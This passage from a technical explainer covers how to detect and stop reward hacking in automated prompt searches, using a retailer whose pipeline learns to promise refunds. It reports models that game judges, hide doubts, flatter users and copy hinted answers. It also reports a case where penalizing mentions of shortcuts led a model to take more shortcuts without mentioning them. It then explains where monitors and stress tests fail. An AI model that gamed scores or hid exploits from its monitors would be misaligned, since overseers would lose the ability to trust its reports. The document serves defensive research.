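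For most pipeline searches, M is also unclear. A judge model that works from a written rubric has learned from an enormous amount of text, but perhaps from no comparisons of this retailer's replies. If staff tuned the rubric against 200 labeled replies, then 200 is a reasonable guess at the amount of task-specific information, though the judge's general knowledge may make it much better than 200 labels alone would. With a benchmark, M should include only the judgments that reflect true quality, which may be fewer than the number of tasks. In Hinted MMLU, half of the stored answers were wrong, and another thousand questions of the same kind would have added no information about whether following hints was a good idea.

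### Stopping after two declines

Checking true quality during the search makes it unnecessary to predict the peak. EvalStop, a program for platforms that train many customers' models on shared computers, tests each model at intervals on tasks separate from the training reward. It stops training after two declines in a row and keeps the best saved version.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a detection problem, in which a good rule stops the runs that are overoptimizing and leaves the rest alone. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing, recall is the share of overoptimizing runs the rule stops, and the false-positive rate is the share of other runs it stops.

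| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop at a fixed point in training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Zhang and colleagues simulated all of these runs by generating curves from formulas, without training any models. In 60% of the runs that used reinforcement learning, the test score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest, it rose until the end, apart from noise. They say the main validation still missing is replaying the rule on real training records.

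The false-positive rates also appear to include other kinds of training job, which the fixed rule never stops. The fixed rule stops every reinforcement learning run, so its false-positive rate among healthy reinforcement learning runs is 100%, not 64.5%. EvalStop's rate among those runs would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

The comparison supports using a measure of quality instead of the training loss, since the simulated loss leveled off in both healthy and overoptimizing runs. But the rule fits these curves closely. With a test after every 15% of training and a peak around 65%, only two or three tests come after the peak. Requiring four declines therefore stopped almost nothing, and testing only after every 30% saved less than 1% of the computing time. The false-positive rate rose to 7.2% when the noise in each test had a standard deviation of 0.05. At 0.12, it was 14%, and recall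 had dropped to 70%.

This rule would probably work less well on a pipeline search, where true quality often levels off instead of rising steadily. If quality is flat and each test has independent noise, any three results in a row have a one in six chance of being in falling order. The rule would then stop 52% of searches within six tests and 77% within ten. Stopping does no harm if quality would have stayed flat, but the search might have been about to find a real improvement.

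Jumps cause the opposite problem. Suppose the refund promise enters the retailer's pipeline and true quality drops by 20 points at once. The next test shows one decline. If the same pipeline still leads at the following test, which uses the same tasks, its score may well be identical. EvalStop resets its count to zero whenever a score doesn't fall, so it could miss the largest possible failure. Comparing each test with the best earlier one would avoid that.

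### How many labels one check takes

A check has to be large enough to tell a real fall from noise. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the change of interest, which statisticians call its power. The number of tasks it needs is then approximately

7.85 × (variance of the difference on one task) / (size of the fall)².

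The constant, (1.96 + 0.84)², comes from the two error rates. Suppose the retailer wants to detect a fall in success from 70% to 65%. If each checkpoint gets its own random messages, the variances add up to 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4375. Dividing by 0.05² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,370 messages per checkpoint.

Using the same messages each time requires far fewer of them, because messages that both pipelines solve, or that neither solves, add no noise. The variance is then the share of messages on which the outcomes differ, minus the square of the fall. If 15% differ, the variance is 0.1475, and about 460 messages are enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends such paired comparisons because they increase statistical power without requiring more messages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that also covers drawing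 several answers to each question.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns of a shortcut that gives half the required sample size. People calculate the size from the variance of one model's score and then reduce it for the correlation between the two models' scores, forgetting that the difference contains the noise of both. Here the shortcut would give about 230 messages, and with that many the retailer would detect the fall only about half the time.

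Large falls are far cheaper to detect:

| Fall in success | Share of messages with different outcomes | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12% | about 2,350 |
| 5 points | 15% | about 460 |
| 10 points | 20% | about 150 |
| 20 points | 30% | about 50 |

The retailer has too few labels to track a slow decline of a point or two per round, but more than enough to look for the refund promise. If a check finds a large drop and eight successive leaders separate it from the last good check, three more checks of about 50 labels each will usually identify the last good pipeline. Each check tests the middle of the remaining range and halves it. This works as long as an exploit stays in once it has entered.

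The judge's marks can reduce the number of expert labels needed to estimate a pipeline's success rate. *CELEUS* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which combines a few evaluated cases with predictions for many others. The retailer would take the judge's average over thousands of messages and correct it by the average difference between expert and judge on the labeled ones. If the two disagree on 5% of messages, with errors equally often in each direction, this method needs about a quarter as many labels as using the experts alone. At 15% disagreement, it needs about 70% as many. The reduction is smaller when an exploit makes the judge less accurate, but the estimate remains correct on average. The correction also measures the proxy gap.

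An operator could also fit the formulas from Gao and colleagues to the first few checks and extrapolate to the peak, but only if quality declines smoothly.

### Checking again and again

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy is to make every check stricter. Allowing each of the ten only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm raises the number of messages needed to detect a 5-point fall from 460 to about 790.

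Checking the results as labels come in causes the same problem within a single check. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If the retailer recalculates it after every label and stops as soon as it excludes zero, each recalculation is another opportunity for that to happen by chance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals constructed so that the probability that any of them misses the true value stays below, say, 5%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences so that an evaluator can stop after any question and still have a valid interval. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one at the same sample size, but clear cases need far fewer labels.

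One way to construct these sequences is through betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each new result at odds that would be fair if the two pipelines were equally good. If they are, the gambler's average wealth stays at one dollar, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. So if the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the retailer can reject equality at the 5% level, no matter how often it checked the results.

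Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, apply this to a model that rewrites its own system prompt. In each round they compared eight new prompts with the current one on 1,500 math and 1,500 general-knowledge questions. A new prompt qualified if it gained at least 2 points in math and lost no more than 2 in general knowledge. Their method reads all the prompts' results in one shared random order, so it needs to collect the current prompt's results only once, and it stops once it has enough evidence to decide the round. It also uses earlier rounds to predict results and tests only the differences between the predicted and actual results, so a bad prediction means it has to read more results but can't make the decision invalid.

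To keep the total error below 5% over any number of rounds, the method allows 3.0% in the first round, 0.76% in the second, 0.34% in the third and so on, in inverse proportion to the square of the round number. In 384 replays of recorded rounds, it read 19.4% of the scores on average and never gave a wrong verdict. In 58% of replays, a prompt that didn't qualify was chosen by a rule that accepted the first prompt to win on three random math questions without losing on a similar sample of general knowledge.

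A fifth of the scores is still about 5,200 per round, far more than the retailer's staff could provide. The guarantee also covers only the verdict that the full set of scores would give, so it doesn't help if the scores are wrong. To protect against exploits, the retailer would have to use expert verdicts to check that quality doesn't fall. It would also have to test fewer candidates and permit a larger loss to keep the number of labels manageable.

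Reusing the check set also makes its scores less reliable. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the winner's curse for benchmark questions that a search reuses, and the same bias affects check messages once their results influence which pipeline is chosen. If the retailer runs five searches with the same 460 messages and each time deploys whichever of ten equally good pipelines scored best on them, the best of the 50 will score up to about 5 points too high on average, which is as large as the fall the check was meant to detect.

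The damage is worse if engineers read the failed messages and add instructions to fix them, because the search is then optimizing directly for the check set. The retailer can slow the damage by passing only "stop" or "continue" back to the search, replacing some of the messages after each run, and keeping a last batch of labels for the pipeline it deploys.

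## Warning signs that need no true scores

The proof that the proxy score cannot locate the peak in real quality applies only to that score. A retailer with no expert labels can still score the replies with a second judge model, reformat the replies to see whether their scores change, or read the prompt that the search has written. Each check adds evidence beyond the proxy score but works only for certain kinds of exploit.

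### A second scorer that only decides when to stop

In the simplest version, the search maximizes one judge model's scores, and a second judge rates each new top candidate. The second judge's ratings don't affect which candidates the search keeps. The search stops when those ratings start to fall.

To see what this can catch, write the two average marks as

first mark = Q + S + E₁

second mark = Q + S + E₂

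Here Q is true quality, S is the error both judges share, and E₁ and E₂ are the errors each makes alone. Selecting for high first marks favors candidates with high Q, S and E₁, but not high E₂ if that error is independent of the rest. On average, the second mark therefore follows Q + S. It drops if the search exploits a quirk of the first judge and true quality falls, but both marks can rise if the search exploits a weakness the judges share.

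The second scorer's usefulness therefore depends on how much its information differs from the first's. A judge model from another company, reading the same transcript, can't look up the order either and would probably score the refund promise just as highly. A short program that compares each promise with the store's policy file would be a crude measure of quality, but it would catch this exploit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a second scorer with the criteria that training never used would also have detected the fall in appropriateness.

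The rule should respond to a fall in the second judge's mark, not to a growing gap between the two marks. Ordinary noise widens the gap between the first judge's mark and true quality even while quality rises. If the second judge's noise is independent, the gap between the two marks widens just as much on average. In the earlier example of such a search, an alarm set at a gap of 8 points would stop the search needlessly.

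### Ensembles of scorers

An ensemble is a group of scorers that mark the same output, and the warning sign is how much their scores disagree. Reward models trained on the same comparisons but from different random starting weights should give similar scores to familiar outputs and more varied scores to unfamiliar ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) for methods that penalize uncertain outputs during training. Such a penalty makes disagreement part of the score, but an operator could instead use disagreement only to decide when to stop.

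Ensembles miss errors that their members share. If five judges each had an independent 30% chance of overrating a given exploit, all five would overrate it only 0.24% of the time. But if 20% of exploits rely on a flaw that all the judges learned from similar text, all the judges will overrate at least 20% of exploits, however many judges the ensemble has.

The best available comparison suggests disagreement between judges is a useful but modest signal. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tested several detectors on 1,200 response pairs that human raters had labeled for gaming, meaning high marks without matching quality. Disagreement between judges had a precision of 67% and a recall of 66%, compared with 52% and 55% for a detector that used only length.

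At least one system for running teams of AI agents includes alarms of this kind. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a module that monitors entropy across judge models, drift in their calibration and inflation of their scores, but gives no figures for how well it detects gaming. A companion module measures drift by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions and has a maximum of 1 bit, and its alarm threshold is 0.877. If an exploit replaced half of a pipeline's replies with completely different ones, the divergence would be only 0.31. The exploit would have to replace about 96% of the replies to set off the alarm.

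### Evaluator Stress Tests

Akter and colleagues' own method changes an output in ways that shouldn't affect its quality and measures whether the mark changes. For each output, the test makes five versions with different formatting, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. It makes another five that keep the format but paraphrase or condense the content. If F is the average drop in the mark after a format change and C is the average drop after a content change, the test calculates

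G = F / (F + C + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It flags the output if G is above 0.6, because the mark then depends mainly on format.

In one published example, a clear summary had F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, so G is 0.35 and the summary passes. A repetitive summary full of bullet points and headers had F = 0.31 and C = −0.12, so G is 1.6 and the test flags it. Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this fails when C is negative. An output with F = 0.10 and C = −0.12 would have G ≈ −5 and pass, even though only its format is helping it. An operator would do better to look at F and C separately.

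The test assumes that reformatting leaves true quality unchanged. About 94% of format changes pass automatic checks that compare the meaning of the original and the rewrite. When people compared 100 samples of each type, they judged 87% of them equivalent. But format sometimes matters to the reader. For example, numbered steps may help a customer who has to return a parcel.

A high G also doesn't prove that the judge overrates the output. Akter and colleagues derive a lower bound on the proxy gap of flagged outputs, but their proof omits a term for the judge's error on the reformatted version. Suppose a reply has a true quality of 0.80, and the judge gives it 0.50 as plain text and 0.75 with bullet points. F is 0.25, so the test may well flag the reply, even though the judge underrates it in both formats.

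#### How well the tests worked

The researchers trained language models of 8 and 70 billion parameters against fixed judges on four tasks, including summarization and long answers with citations. The headline results of 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall are for summarization with GPT-4 as judge. Across all conditions, the full system had 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. About 17% of outputs involved gaming, so in every 1,000 outputs the system would catch about 129 of 171 gamed outputs and raise about 51 false alarms.

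Flags are less reliable when gaming is rare. If 2% of outputs involved gaming, with the same recall and the reported false-positive rate of 6.2%, about four out of five flags would be false. At the start of a search, the retailer should therefore watch the share of replies that the test flags rather than individual replies.

These results come from three detectors together: the stress test, a tracker of the correlation between judge marks and human scores, and a check on whether the model's reasoning supports its answers. The stress test alone caught 76% of gaming that depended on format, but only 14% of confident false statements, 12% of sycophantic agreement and 18% of invented citations. The correlation tracker caught 67 to 71% of those last three types, but a retailer without human scores can't run it. The refund promise would probably escape the stress test too, because it earns a high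 mark in any format.

The reported early warning also depends on human scores, so it isn't evidence that an alarm can work without labels. Akter and colleagues found that the alarm came a median of three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) before human raters noticed a decline. In their main example, the correlation between GPT-4's marks and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the correlation tracker raised the alarm at the fourth. Tracking this correlation requires people to score outputs at every checkpoint. The published procedure also collects 100 labeled samples during the first five checkpoints and allows no alarms until the sixth, so it could not have produced the alarm at the fourth.

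Human labels also determined the 0.6 threshold. Akter and colleagues tried an uncalibrated version that flags outputs whose G is above the 90th percentile of recent values. It did nearly as well, but it will flag roughly a tenth of outputs even in a search without gaming. If gaming increases slowly, its threshold rises too.

The idea seems to extend beyond the rewrites originally tested. With three new kinds of change, such as reordering sentences or making formal text casual, the F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. The retailer could design changes for its own judge, for example by removing praise for the customer and checking how far the mark drops, but it would need some idea of what the judge might wrongly reward.

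### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal an exploit that its outputs don't. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. Huang and colleagues found that, in the deeper layers, responses with the same human preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. The more similar two responses' hidden states were, the closer their reward scores tended to be.

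Huang and colleagues used this to improve a reward model during training, not to decide when to stop. Their method feeds the policy's current hidden states into the reward model and retrains a small part of it after each round. Win rates rose by 5.2 to 8.0 points on the dialogue benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3 points on summarization. The retraining needs no new human labels because it uses the reward model's current highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the better and worse examples. If an exploit gets the top score, the retraining trains the model to prefer that exploit.

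An alarm based on the same finding might flag responses with similar hidden states but very different reward scores. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, and their correlations come from ordinary preference data, which may contain few exploits. Akter and colleagues included a probe-based detector in their comparison. Probes are usually small classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states, and they need labeled examples for training. The detector's F1 score was 0.651, slightly below the 0.66 for disagreement between judges.

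Internal signals may have one advantage in pipeline search: GEPA doesn't change the model's weights, so a detector trained at the start would not have to adapt to a changing network. But the operator needs access to hidden states, which providers of hosted models rarely allow.

### Reading the optimized prompt

GEPA writes its changes in plain language, so an operator can spot some problems by reading them, without a statistical test. One example is a prompt that tells the drafter to promise every unhappy customer a refund. Biddulph and Carroll measured how often such reading reveals an exploit, in the same searches with flawed rewards that lowered the true reward. They had GPT-5 check whether the optimized prompt stated the exploit. For the models they had trained by reinforcement learning, they checked the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before answering. Monitor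 recall is the share of actual exploits for which the prompt or the reasoning states what the model is doing.

In Word Chain, where models score higher by hiding their doubts, recall was 0.93 for prompts that led to frequent hacking but only 0.01 for chains of thought. In Targeted Sycophancy, recall for chains of thought was 0.45 in the models that hacked most. A second judge, Claude Opus 5, more readily counted vague reasoning as a statement of the exploit and would have raised this recall to about 0.75, which Biddulph and Carroll say is still clearly below the recall for prompts. The two judges disagreed on 18% of chains of thought but only 4% of prompts, because prompts usually state the exploit as an explicit instruction.

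The 0.93 figure comes from searches in which the researchers had told the rewriting model to look for exploits. Among ordinary Word Chain searches, only one produced prompts that led to frequent hacking, and recall on those prompts was 0.32. This is still much better than 0.01, but a single search is weak evidence of how openly an ordinary rewriting model would describe an exploit.

The comparison also favors prompts because the researchers chose exploits that require no reasoning. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything about it. For more complicated exploits, the reasoning may reveal as much as the prompt. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o to read a more advanced model's reasoning during coding tasks. It detected reward hacking much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. A pipeline operator can read both the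 prompt and any reasoning the drafting model produces.

False alarms were uncommon in two of the three tasks. Among prompts with a hacking rate of 20% or less, the monitor flagged 2 of 47 in Targeted Sycophancy and 2 of 39 in Word Chain. In Hinted MMLU it flagged 30 of 56, but most of these prompts contained the instruction to hack, and the model didn't follow it reliably. Such a flag is useful to an operator deciding when to stop, because it can reveal the exploit before much damage occurs.

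#### Deleting the exploit

An operator who finds the exploit in the prompt may be able to remove it instead of returning to an earlier candidate. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete only the instructions that caused hacking. In all three tasks, this lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced hacking. The operator can then keep improvements that the search found after the exploit appeared, which early stopping would lose.

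The deletion works better if the editor knows what to look for. In Word Chain, Gemini received a description of the exploit in one test and only a general definition of gaming in another:

| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.39 | 47% |
| After deletion, exploit described | 0.49 | 25% |
| After deletion, general definition only | 0.41 | 43% |

With the general definition, the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to someone who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. The monitor that checked prompts also had a description of the exploit, so its recall might be lower for an unknown exploit. The retailer's staff know the refund policy and what customers ask for, so they should be closer to the second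 row than the third.

Even with the description, a quarter of the Word Chain responses were hacks, and some prompts cause hacking without describing it. One such prompt called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it more likely to copy the answer from the script. In an earlier version of Word Chain, some prompts told the model never to use a weak link between words and always to make the chain three words long. When it couldn't do both, it typically used a weak link and didn't say so. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such instructions are odd or unnecessary.

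Reading the prompt can't reveal an exploit that the model already uses without instruction. If the retailer's drafter promised refunds from the start, the search could gain the high marks without writing a line about them. Long prompts also take effort to check, but Biddulph and Carroll could cut most of them to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward. The shorter versions still stated the exploit. They expect similar benefits when a search rewrites program code, but Biddulph and Carroll didn't test this. With a system such as Meta-Harness, someone would have to read the retrieval logic and memory code as well as the prompts.

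### When the alarm steers the search

If an operator discards every candidate that sets off an alarm and lets the search continue, not setting off the alarm becomes part of the score. The search then favors both candidates without exploits and those with exploits that the alarm can't detect.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case from Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

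Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, features that indicate hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a 10% drop, even though hacking had increased overall.

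In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it is only one comparison between two runs. The penalty changed the model's weights directly, whereas GEPA would only select among prompts. Selection could still have a similar effect, because it would remove prompts that state an exploit and keep those that imply it.

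Using an alarm to guide training can work. Akter and colleagues used their detectors to trigger changes during training, such as cutting the scores of flagged outputs by 20% or switching judges. The share of comparisons in which human raters preferred the model's outputs rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. However, the ten checkpoints may have been too few for the model to learn to avoid the alarm, and the system included the tracker that uses human scores. When they separately trained models to keep gaming the judge while passing the stress test, the detector kept some value, but its precision fell from 74% to 66% and its recall from 79% to 69%.

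In Bhardwaj's system, the monitors' findings also affect the search. They go into the judge's assessment, and a rejection sends the team of agents back for redesign. After five redesigns, or once the cost exceeds three times the budget, a person reviews the case. Limiting redesigns is sensible because each one is another chance to produce something that the monitors miss.

### Stopping for good or trying again

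The retailer has to decide what to do at the first alarm. Suppose it scans each new candidate prompt for exploits. Each candidate has a 5% chance of containing an exploit that the scan always catches and a 0.5% chance of containing one that it always misses. As in the earlier example, true quality without an exploit rises from 0.60 toward 0.70, and an exploit lowers it by 0.20 and wins every later comparison. A full search tries 60 candidates.

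| Response to an alarm | Candidates tried on average | Final pipelines with an exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 60 | 97% | 0.50 |
| Stop for good and return the previous leader | 19 | 9% | 0.631 |
| Discard the candidate and continue | 60 | 26% | 0.643 |
| Restart until a full search raises no alarm | 414 | 27% | 0.641 |

Any response is much better than ignoring the alarm. Stopping for good leaves the fewest exploits, but it usually ends the search while real improvements are still available. With these figures, discarding gives slightly higher average quality than stopping. Stopping would be better if an exploit lowered quality by more than about 27 points instead of 20. Restarting has almost the same result as discarding but takes about seven times as many candidates.

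This assumes that the rewriting model learns nothing from the alarms. If it is told why each candidate was rejected, it may start to disguise the same exploits better. Suppose this raises the chance of an undetected exploit from 0.5% to 2% per candidate. Discarding flagged candidates then leaves an exploit in 70% of final pipelines, and average quality falls to 0.56. Stopping at the first alarm avoids this, because the search ends before the model can use the feedback.

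Restarting from scratch also avoids it, as long as nothing carries over between searches. But if engineers adjust the rewriting model's instructions after each alarm, they are themselves searching for a setup that the scan doesn't catch.

A retailer that wants to continue the search after an alarm could discard flagged candidates without telling the rewriting model why, and use a different kind of alarm to decide when to stop. For example, it could use the scan to discard candidates, and use the program that checks promises against store policy only to end the search. The program would remain a fair test of the final pipeline, as long as the retailer doesn't restart the search whenever it dislikes the result.
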